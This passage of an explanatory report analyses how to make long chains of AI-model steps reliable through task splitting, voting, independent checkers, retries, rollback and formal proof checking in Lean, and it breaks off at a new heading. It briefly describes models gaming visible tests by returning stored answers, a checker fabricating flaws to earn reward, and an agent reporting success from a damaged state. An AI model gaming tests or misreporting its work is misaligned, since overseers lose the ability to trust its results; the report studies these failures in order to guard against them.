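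When steps change files or websites, an error in one step can affect later steps even if each starts with a fresh prompt. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive computer tasks, one agent uploaded receipts, wrongly removed them, couldn't find them again and reported failure. The next agent started from the damaged state, misread its own assignment as an instruction to upload the missing receipt, and reported success. Splitting the work this way lowered overall performance unless the agents also received demonstrations.

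Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, varied how many subtasks each agent handled and kept the model, tools and subtasks the same. The agents worked out the VAT on 40 invented cross-border transactions. One agent handling all five subtasks was right 72% of the time, five agents with one subtask each were right 77% of the time, and two intermediate arrangements were each right 83% of the time. The intermediate arrangements' advantage over five agents fell short of the threshold Santos had set beforehand, so the evidence that an intermediate size is best is weak.

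Santos also inserted a false record in the correct format. It lowered accuracy in every arrangement, and lowered it most where the work was split most finely. Workers with narrow tasks had less of the surrounding case to compare the record with, which may explain the difference. A filter like MAKER's would not have caught this record, because its format was correct.

### Choosing the split

Meyerson and colleagues built a preliminary system for multiplication in which the model itself chooses how to split the problem. In this system, gpt-4.1-mini proposes several ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, along with a rule for combining their answers. Other calls to the same model vote for one of the proposals. The system then splits each simpler problem in the same way, to a fixed depth of five, and also uses votes to choose the answers and how to combine them.

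With enough votes, it solved every test problem that multiplied two 5-digit numbers and reached the researchers' target of 95% with two 6-digit numbers. A single call did worse on both. The model chose the splits, but people supplied the instruction to split, the voting and the depth limit. Multiplication is also a favourable case, since textbooks explain how to break it up.

Models did worse when they had to split less familiar work. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) asked three open-weight models to work out short programs from examples of their inputs and outputs. Splitting each of the 200 tasks into subgoals raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 5 tasks to 15, and the best model solved only 20. All three models are small and old by late 2026 standards, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The paper argues more broadly that a good split depends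 on what the solver can do, so nobody can judge a split from the task alone.

Many tasks also can't be split into steps in advance. A programmer looking for a fault, for example, doesn't know all the steps at the start because each finding determines what to examine next. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework would have to handle an unknown number of steps and steps of different kinds. They suggest treating the creation of each subtask as a step with its own vote, but leave open whether some important problems have no usable split.

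Designing the split may itself be hard to split into small steps. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), ordinary software prepared the choices, so models only had to pick among them. On four tasks, models with half a billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. The exception was inventing a label for an unlabelled shape, where scores ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The scores rise in jumps of about 11 points, which suggests the test had very few items. But the prepared choices depend on such labels, so a person had to write the labels before the small models could do well.

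If a task is split incorrectly, the final answer can be wrong even when every step is done correctly. Suppose a model divides a long multiplication into single-digit products but does not shift each row one place further left than the row above. Every product and sum may be right, and every vote unanimous, but the answer will still be wrong. To detect the mistake, the system has to check the final answer, for example by dividing it by one of the original numbers.

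## Checking, retrying and rolling back

Dividing a product by one of its factors can expose a mistake that voting didn't catch, because the division doesn't repeat the steps that went wrong. A procedure can use such checks throughout a chain. In the simplest loop, the model produces a result for one step and a checker accepts or rejects it. An accepted result becomes the input to the next step. Otherwise the model tries again from the same starting point.

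Checkers make mistakes too. Accepting a wrong result puts an error into the chain, while rejecting a right one wastes an attempt.

### The error rate of accepted results

Let ε be the step error rate, f the chance that the checker accepts a wrong result, and g the chance that it rejects a right one. An attempt is right and accepted with probability (1 − ε)(1 − g), and wrong but accepted with probability εf. The *accepted-error rate*, q, is the share of accepted results that are wrong:

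q = εf / (εf + (1 − ε)(1 − g))

If t independent checks must all accept a result, Zhao and colleagues replace f with fᵗ and (1 − g) with (1 − g)ᵗ. A chain of n steps then fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ if attempts are independent, the rates are the same at every step, and nothing repairs an error after the checker accepts it.

The table uses a step error rate of 0.049, which Zhao and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra on 16-digit arithmetic. The hypothetical checker accepts 10% of wrong results and rejects 5% of right ones.

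| Checks per result | Accepted-error rate | Model calls per step | Checks per step | 100-step chain fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 0.54% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.057% | 1.16 | 2.33 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 1.23 | 3.68 | 0.6% |

A mediocre checker can therefore make a long chain reliable if its mistakes are independent. The model makes only 23% more calls with three checks than with none, even though about three-quarters of the results they reject are correct.

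### Each check multiplies the odds

The same calculation is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows that each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted result is right by

(1 − g) / f

This is how many times as often the checker accepts right results as wrong ones. For the checker in the table, it is 0.95/0.1, or 9.5. The odds start at about 19 to 1 and rise to 184 to 1 after one check, 1,752 to 1 after two and 16,640 to 1 after three. The number of checks needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the target. Making errors a thousand times rarer takes about three more checks.

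If the checker accepts right and wrong results equally often, the factor is 1 and the odds never change, however many checks the procedure adds. For example, a checker that accepts 90% of right results is useless if it also accepts 90% of wrong ones. If a checker accepts wrong results more often than right ones, reversing its verdicts makes it useful.

Unlike voting, checking can work when the right answer is not the most common one. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 9.5, passing four independent checks would raise those odds from 9 to 1 against to about 905 to 1 in favour. This would take about 12 model calls per accepted result.

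Voting can be better than checking when the model is already accurate. With a step error rate of 0.049, each vote of lead multiplies the odds of a correct result by about 19, twice as much as a check from the table. If a check takes 0.874 times as much compute as a model call, three checks per result and voting to a lead of four both take the compute of about 4.4 calls per step. If errors are independent, a 100-step chain would fail about 0.07% of the time with voting, compared with 0.6% with the checks. Checks are more useful when they take little compute or catch mistakes that the model tends to repeat.

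Aksu works through a case that favours checking much more. The model is right 55% of the time, and the checker accepts 80% of right results and 20% of wrong ones. Five checks bring the error rate below one in a thousand, using about 33 calls including retries. Aksu estimates that a majority vote would need about 1,400 samples. Voting until one answer leads by enough would need about 350, still ten times as many as checking.

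### Checks that share a blind spot

These gains depend on each check adding new evidence. Aksu proves that checkers who all work from the same evidence can't beat the best possible decision based on that evidence. For example, five reviewers who read the same summary can't find a mistake that the summary leaves out.

Repeating one checker can also fail because it accepts some wrong results every time. Suppose the checker in the table always accepts 5% of wrong results and accepts each of the others about 5.3% of the time. Its average false-acceptance rate is still 10%, so one check leaves a 100-step chain failing 42% of the time, as before. But a second check lowers the failure rate only to 26%, instead of 5.5%, and a third doesn't lower it further.

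Adding more checks makes the accepted results worse. With ten checks, the failure rate rises to 35%, because 40% of correct results fail at least one check while the undetectable errors always pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, warn that running a check with different random seeds doesn't remove this kind of blind spot. An average false-acceptance rate therefore isn't enough to predict how well several checks will work together.

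In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026) asked a small Qwen3 model to find particular words in short texts and simulated a judge that gave the wrong verdict 25% of the time. Over 10,000 runs, adding judges reduced the rate of wrong selections as their formula predicted. But the researchers generated the judges' mistakes independently at random, so the result confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that real judges make mistakes independently.

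### More retries don't make accepted results more accurate

Suppose the model can try each step at most M times, and the task stops if the checker rejects all M attempts at a step. Liu and colleagues show that raising M makes the system less likely to run out of attempts but doesn't change the share of accepted results that are wrong. Each attempt starts from the same state and goes through the same check, so a result accepted on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first.

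If w is the chance that the checker rejects an attempt, all M attempts fail with probability wᴹ. The chain finishes with every step right with probability

((1 − wᴹ)(1 − q))ⁿ

More retries bring the first factor close to 1, but only a better checker or a more accurate model can improve the second. The table applies this to the 100-step chain with the original checker, assuming it has no blind spots.

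| Attempts allowed per step | Success with one check | Success with three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 3% |
| 3 | 54% | 53% |
| 5 | 58% | 97% |
| 10 | 58% | 99.4% |

With one check, the success rate stops rising at 58%, however many retries are allowed. The stricter procedure does worse when it has only two attempts, because it rejects more results and often runs out of attempts. When a system runs out of attempts, it stops and the user knows that the task is unfinished, but the user gets no such warning when a wrong result passes the check.

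With unlimited retries, the chance of success approaches (1 − q)ⁿ. To guarantee a failure probability of at most δ with some finite number of retries, the accepted-error rate must therefore satisfy

q < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n)

For small δ this is close to δ/n. A 100-step chain with a 5% target needs an accepted-error rate below 0.051%. Two checks in the example give 0.057%, which is slightly too high, while three give 0.006%. A million-step chain with the same target would need fewer than about one error in 19 million accepted results.

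This is a worst-case requirement, because it assumes that an error stays in the chain once the checker accepts it. A system that can find and repair earlier mistakes may succeed with a less accurate checker. Liu and colleagues also assume that a rejection does not affect the next attempt. Telling the model why the checker rejected its answer could make the next attempt more accurate, or could help the model produce a wrong answer that passes.

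This distinction helps to interpret two error rates that Rautenberg and Schippkus report. Their "pipeline failure" means that the judge accepted none of the answers, and its rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The rate would be zero if the judge approved everything. If the model is right half the time and the judge errs 25% of the time, ten attempts leave only a 0.1% chance that the judge accepts nothing, but 25% of accepted answers are still wrong. Requiring a majority of 17 further judgments to approve an accepted answer would cut that to about 0.4%, if the judgments were independent.

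A high retry limit need not take much computation, because most steps use few of their attempts. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 100-step task with a limit of 12 attempts per step and a checker that rejects half of all attempts. The limit allows 1,200 attempts, but the system makes fewer than 200 on average. If at most one in 5,000 accepted results is wrong, the task succeeds more than 95% of the time.

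### The cost of rejecting right answers

Requiring a result to pass every check is inefficient when the checker often rejects correct results. At a false-rejection rate of 30%, only about 6% of correct results pass eight independent checks, so the model has to keep replacing good work.

Liu and colleagues show that a majority vote among the checks avoids this problem if the checker accepts more than half of right results and fewer than half of wrong ones. The table compares the two rules for a million-step chain that is allowed to fail 1% of the time. The step error rate is again 0.049, and the false-acceptance rate is 10%.

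| Rule | False-rejection rate | Checks per result | Model calls per step | Checks per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must accept | 5% | 7 | 1.5 | 11 |
| All must accept | 30% | 8 | 18 | 146 |
| Majority must accept | 30% | 25 | 1.1 | 27 |

The majority rule needs more checks on each result but fewer overall, because it rarely rejects a correct result. Stopping at the first rejection would reduce the 146 checks to about 55, but the model would still have to make 18 calls per step. Both rules assume independent checks. Neither can reach the target if the checker has a blind spot like the one described earlier, because errors that the checker always misses would pass under either rule.

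### How often to check

When checks cost money, checking every step may be wasteful. A procedure can instead check after every k steps and save the state as a *checkpoint* if the work passes. If the work fails, the procedure rolls back to the last checkpoint and repeats all k steps.

Zhao and colleagues calculate the best interval for a perfect checker that costs c model calls each time, however many steps it covers. A segment of k steps is right with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so it takes (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ attempts on average. Each attempt costs k + c. The average cost per completed step is therefore

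(k + c) / (k(1 − ε)ᵏ)

Frequent checks make c a large share of the cost, while infrequent ones mean repeating more work after a mistake. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives k² + ck = c/β, where β = −ln(1 − ε), and so

k = (√(c² + 4c/β) − c) / 2

When the step error rate is 0.049 and each check uses 0.874 times the resources of a model call, the best interval between checks is about 3.8 steps, which rounds to 4.

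| Steps between checks | Average cost per step, in model calls |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 1.66 |
| 16 | 2.36 |
| 100 | 153 |

Intervals close to the best one are almost as efficient. Checking every three or five steps takes less than 2% more work than checking every four, but checking only at the end of a 100-step chain takes about 100 times as much.

When errors are rare and checks take little work, the best interval is roughly √(c/ε), so making errors four times rarer doubles the interval. J. W. Young's rule for how often a long computer job should save its state has the same form, with an extra factor of √2. The factor differs because a crash is noticeable at once and wastes half a segment on average, while a wrong step goes unnoticed until the next check, so the procedure always repeats the whole segment.

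The square-root rule applies only if a check takes the same amount of work regardless of segment length. If a checker has to reread every step, the work may grow in proportion to the length of the segment, and checking each step separately then takes the least total work.

Combining the two methods can take fewer model calls than using either alone. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a chain of 1,020 steps, an imperfect check equivalent to 0.2 of a model call and a perfect segment check equivalent to 2. Segment checks alone take about 1.81 calls per step. Two imperfect checks on every step take 1.63 and still leave up to a 5% chance of failure. One imperfect check on every step with a perfect check every 51 steps takes 1.41 and leaves no errors.

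### Undoing steps that have already passed

Rolling back to the last checkpoint helps only if that checkpoint is correct. If the checker has already accepted an error, repeating later steps won't remove it, so the procedure has to return to a checkpoint from before the error.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies checkers that score partial answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. It shows that small scoring errors can build up when a model uses the scores to choose each piece of an answer without reconsidering earlier ones. In one example, a model writes strings of the letters "a", "b" and "c", and every string without a "c" is equally good. The checker correctly rules out "c" but gives slightly too high a score to strings that end in "a".

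If the model overrates continuations that start with "a" by 10%, it picks "a" about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This hardly matters in a short string. Over 10,000 letters, it produces about 238 extra a's, nearly five times the standard deviation, so almost every long string the model writes has noticeably too many. Every string is still valid, but the goal was to sample evenly from the valid strings, and the model no longer does.

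The VGB algorithm sometimes erases the last piece of the answer instead of adding another. It chooses between these moves at random, with probabilities based on the checker's scores. When the checker overrates a partial answer, VGB moves into it too often but also backs out too often, and the two effects cancel. In the long run, the finished answers have the right distribution even if the scores for partial answers are wrong, as long as the scores for finished answers are right. VGB gave more accurate distributions than simpler methods when generating balanced brackets and Python test cases.

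Backtracking also helps when a mistake becomes visible only later. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a checker whose scores lag one step behind, so they show whether the previous step was good but can't help the model choose the current one. A procedure has to backtrack to use that information, because retrying the current step can't fix the previous one. The threshold of Liu and colleagues leaves out this kind of later repair. Backtracking works for text that a model can erase, but not for actions such as sending a payment.

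### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Liu and colleagues' experiments don't test the guarantee, because their procedures continue with a fallback answer when no candidate passes. Zhao and colleagues tested their formulas more directly on GPT-6 Astra, setting their predictions before running the final tests.

In the arithmetic task, each of 16 steps multiplied a number by one constant, added a second constant and kept the last 16 digits. Without checks, the model got 51 of 100 chains right, close to the 45% expected from a constant error rate of 0.049 per step. On another 100 chains, the researchers compared voting, checks on each step, rollback, and a combination of checks and rollback, with a target of 90% success.

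Before the test, they had used their selection rule to choose rollback every four steps. This method failed on 1 of 100 chains, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. It used the equivalent of 25.2 model calls per chain, the fewest of any method that met the target. This matched their forecast and was slightly above the 23.8 that the simple formula gives.

In a separate test, the researchers counted each perfect segment check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Of the intervals they tried, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively used the fewest calls in total, as predicted.

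However, the rollback method relied on ordinary code outside the model, which combined the constants in each segment into a single multiplication and addition for the segment check. Anyone with those combined constants could compute the segment's result in one step instead of four. The experiment is good evidence that the formula can pick an efficient interval when a reliable check exists, but it doesn't show that the model could have supplied the check itself.

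In the second task, Zhao and colleagues tested 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, in which each problem used an earlier answer.

| Procedure | Final answer right | Every answer right | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole chain | 65 | 64 | 1,311 |
| One problem at a time, full history shown | 67 | 65 | 35,124 |
| One problem at a time, only needed results shown, with checks | 70 | 70 | 3,217 |

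Here the model itself accepted or rejected each answer. The procedure with checks got six more chains fully right than the single call, a difference that would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the two were equally reliable. Its advantage over the version with full history could come from its shorter prompts as well as the checks. The single call was right on more than 90% of chains and used less than half as much input, so checking every step is worthwhile mainly when the remaining failures have serious consequences.

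Because GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied widely between steps, some segments of the arithmetic chains need many more repetitions than the average suggests. Zhao and colleagues show that the cost formula still gives upper and lower limits if the chance of error stays within a known range after every rollback. But if the model always makes the same mistake at some step, it will repeat that mistake after each rollback.

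As a checker, the model also accepted naturally occurring mistakes at a different rate from mistakes the researchers had planted. An evaluator who measures false acceptance only with planted mistakes could therefore put the wrong rate into every formula above.

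## How well models check their own work

The formulas for checking take the checker's error rates as given and assume its mistakes are unrelated to mistakes in the work. The second assumption is most doubtful when a model checks its own answers, because whatever led it to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer.

### When checking is easier than solving

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand can mean trying two dozen prime numbers, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, while checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits in 27 rows, columns and boxes. Checking also takes different steps from solving, so a mistake in the solution is unlikely to recur in the check.

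Checking an answer to an open factual question is no easier than producing one. Someone asked whether a village school opened in 1911 has to know the year or look it up, just as they would if asked when it opened. A model that misremembers the year will probably approve its own wrong answer.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped most with mathematics, Sudoku and a standard type of logic problem. It helped less with general knowledge and specialist science, where judging an answer takes about as much knowledge as giving one.

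Rūsiņš Freivalds published a shortcut for checking a matrix product in the 1970s, although the researchers argue that there is none. To test whether A × B = C, the checker multiplies B by a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times the same column. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, and each repetition with a new column at least halves the chance of missing the error. One round takes about 3n² multiplications for n×n matrices, compared with n³ for computing the product the ordinary way. How easy a task is to check therefore depends partly on whether the checker knows a good method.

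### Early results, 2023 and 2024

The first studies of self-correction were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to revise their answers without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes became less accurate. Accuracy can easily fall when a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gets 80 of 100 questions right and then changes ten answers at random, on average it will spoil eight right answers and have a chance to fix only two wrong ones.

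Song and colleagues (2024) studied the gap between generating and verifying, the improvement a model gets from filtering its own answers. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, the gap grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining, and models could improve themselves on Sudoku but not on factual recall. Song's team tested only base models, which have not been trained further to act as assistants.

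Stroebl and colleagues (2024) examined why accuracy levels off when models resample answers against imperfect tests. More samples can't raise accuracy above one minus the accepted-error rate, and the same limit applies to retries against any imperfect checker. Lu and colleagues tested this limit on 144 solver-checker pairs, giving the solver up to ten attempts. The limit predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three, as expected if accuracy approaches the limit gradually.

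The limit is lowest on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong, but if it is right only 10% of the time, half of accepted answers are wrong.

Repeating a check can make a harness more likely to accept a wrong answer, depending on how it combines the verdicts. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a check that accepts a particular wrong answer a quarter of the time. If the harness requires a majority of three independent checks to pass, it would accept that answer about 16% of the time. If it requires only one of the three to pass, it would accept the answer about 58% of the time. A harness that reruns a failed check in case the failure was a fluke is using the one-pass rule.

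### Models that have already checked

Lu and colleagues measure a checker's value by how much more accurate the solver's answers are when only the accepted ones are counted. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. A model accepted another model's mistakes more often when their solutions were more similar. Strong reasoning models such as Qwen3 gained almost nothing from checking their own answers.

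One likely reason is that these models had already checked their work while solving the problem, so the mistakes that remained were ones they tend to miss. The researchers found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Measuring a check by how much it improves accuracy can make a useful check look unimportant. A solver that is right 98% of the time can gain at most two percentage points, even from a perfect checker. But in a 100-step chain with independent errors, gaining those two points on every step raises the chain's success rate from 13% to 100%.

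### The same error in two places

A model may miss its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error in the user's message in one version and in the model's own reply in the other. In the second version, the model then continued the reply. The errors ranged from a claim that 1 + 1 is 3 to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions.

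Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (success rate when the error is the model's) / (success rate when the error is the user's)

A blind spot of zero means the model recovers equally well in both cases. The average across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, in a comparison that did not focus on its reasoning.

The models often had the knowledge they needed, since adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui blames the training data, because the usual collections of example answers almost never show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples rich in such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which learn from many such examples, had a small blind spot or did better with their own errors.

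Planted errors may be easier to recognise than the mistakes a model makes naturally. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if the user had written them. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. A harness can easily present a model's earlier result as someone else's work, but this is likely to catch only a small share of natural errors.

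### Seeing the same thing again

Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't help a model check it if the model misreads the problem the same way each time. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small open-weight models questions about medical images. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context, without seeing the correct ones. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

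The researchers also had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written each answer. They adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were. The odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written the answer itself.

Solving the problem again didn't provide an independent check either. When a model's first answer was wrong, a second attempt made without seeing it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. Using the verdicts as feedback over five rounds corrected at most 5.9% of the initially wrong answers. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96% of them were still wrong at the end and had the model's approval.

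A narrower question worked somewhat better. When a second attempt disagreed with the first, the researchers asked the model for a neutral question about the image that would distinguish the two answers. A fresh call then answered that question without seeing either answer, and its response determined whether the approval stood. In a trial, this withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. By the odds rule, this check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by only about 1.16.

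The finished method, MirageCheck, accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best alternative that also judged without seeing the proposed answer. Medical images are unusually hard to check. Five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points more often on medical benchmarks than on general ones, so the 71% figure is a poor guide to performance on other tasks, especially for frontier models.

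### Judging written proofs

Stronger models have also judged mathematical proofs. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open-weight models a set of AI-written proofs for olympiad-level problems. Human experts had already graded every proof.

The researchers report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

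Checkers with the same balanced accuracy can improve a chain by different amounts. The hypothetical checkers below all score 87.7%. The last column shows the factor by which passing one check multiplies the odds that a result is right.

| Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 20% | 17 |
| 12.3% | 12.3% | 7 |
| 20% | 4.6% | 5 |

The judge's instructions affected these rates considerably. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading generally made models reject correct proofs, and it lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3 points. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs about 13 points more often than the frontier models did, but the two groups' average rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only about 1 point.

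Naik and colleagues found two common ways that a judge accepted a flawed proof. It either repeated the faulty argument and agreed with it, or filled in a missing argument and credited the proof with it. One of their new prompts used the second tendency by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial.

Using a set of 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found all but a few of the errors in 140 flawed proofs, while the strictest single prompt found 108. The researchers had tuned the prompts on those same proofs, so this result is better evidence of what the model can recognise than of its error rate on new work. A second set, tested on further proofs, accepted a proof if at least eight of 12 calls approved it. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Varying the instructions can therefore make one model's checks more useful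 than repeating the same check, which Li and Hai found barely helped.

### Training a model to find its own flaws

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. The researchers trained the model to assess its own proofs more strictly.

The researchers first trained a checker to predict the scores that mathematicans had given to proofs: 0, 0.5 or 1. The checker could get full reward by predicting the right score even if it made up the flaws it reported, so they trained another model to judge whether those flaws were real. They then trained the proof writer with a reward based 76% on the quality of its proof and 24% on how accurately it assessed that proof.

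For competition problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Human experts found that it had fully solved 11 of 12 problems from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and 5 of 6 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

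If the checks were independent, passing 64 of them would be very strong evidence that a proof is correct, because a flawed proof with a 90% chance of passing each check would pass them all only about 0.1% of the time. The rule also requires a checker that rarely rejects correct proofs, since a false-rejection rate of 1% per check would block nearly half of them.

The main remaining danger is a flaw that the model misses every time. Training could reinforce this blind spot. In the last two rounds, an automated process labelled new proofs for training the checker, marking a proof correct if no check found a genuine problem. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but agreement on most proofs wouldn't rule out a rare flaw that every check misses.

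### Tests, types and proofs

Some checkers run software instead of relying on a model's judgment. They aren't affected by the model's misconceptions, but each tests only part of what a user may care about.

| Checker | What a pass establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected outputs on the chosen inputs | Its behaviour on other inputs, or the expected outputs |
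| Type checker | Operations receive the kinds of data that the language's rules require | The calculation, such as adding where the program should subtract |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | The formal statement may not be the one its author intended |

Yang and colleagues treat the tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, as complete verification. This is reasonable for a benchmark that defines a correct program as one that passes its tests. But someone who uses the program also needs it to work on untested inputs.

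A model can game tests that it can see, for example by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Hiding some tests from the model makes this harder. If the model writes its own tests, the same misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the program and the tests.

Numerical tests of mathematical claims can also miss errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a procedure for research in economic theory that tests claims with simulations and has one AI system try to refute them. Some of the simulations used only one random seed, so a claim could have passed them and still fail with a different seed. The paper also warns that a false lemma would go undetected if the proposer and the checker both accepted it.

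Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematical statements and proofs. Its chief architect explains in a talk, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), that it relies on a small trusted core, called the kernel, and that users can export proofs for independent checking. The model that writes a proof can be unreliable as long as the kernel is correct. Even thousands of failed attempts by the model don't make an accepted proof more likely to be wrong.

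The kernel is software too, so it can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, mentions one that affected the kernel's soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts an invalid proof. Checking an exported proof with separately written software reduces the risk of accepting an invalid proof because of one such bug.

Until recently, writing a proof in enough detail for Lean to check took so much work that few mathematicians did it for their own papers. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI has changed this, and gives instructions that a mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can follow.

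### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that about half of the results were unverified at release.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

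According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. We would expect this if Lean catches such errors, but a single mistake is very little evidence. Three withdrawals out of 722 put the error rate at 0.4% at minimum, because a day was far too short for anyone to examine all the manuscripts.

Lean code doesn't always cover a paper's main claim. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases, the code didn't state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said the code proved more.

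A later release shows the same difference in coverage. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's standard smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that, according to a public build, Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One would be enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also claim that there are infinitely many.

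### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even when the code proves what appears to be the main theorem, the formal statement may not match the intended one. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a version stated for natural numbers is false.

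People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code required a, b and c to be positive whole numbers smaller than 1, the theorem would be true simply because no such numbers exist, and Lean would rightly accept a short proof of it.

A person can find such a mistake quickly in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all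 carefully.

Running the check can also take a lot of computing power and memory. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, but it compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Sometimes the original question is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how AI solved a problem by Paul Erdős and produced a Lean proof. The version posted online was so vague that readers weren't sure what Erdős had meant. Lean could confirm that the proof established a particular formal statement, but people had to decide whether that statement was a fair reading of the question.

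Testing a statement on simple cases can expose mistakes, as trying zeros does for the faulty version of Fermat's theorem. A successful proof can also be evidence that the definitions are right. Xena considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification is correct, presumably because a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false. A proof does less to rule out a statement that is weaker than intended, since a weaker statement is easier to prove.

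## Whether models build reliable procedures themselves

A model that misses many of its own mistakes can still do reliable work if it arranges the work so that mistakes are rare or easy to catch. In the million-move MAKER run, people arranged the work this way. It is harder to find out whether models would do so themselves, given only a goal and a budget, and the best-known experiment on long procedures prevented them from trying.

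### The dispute over the Towers of Hanoi

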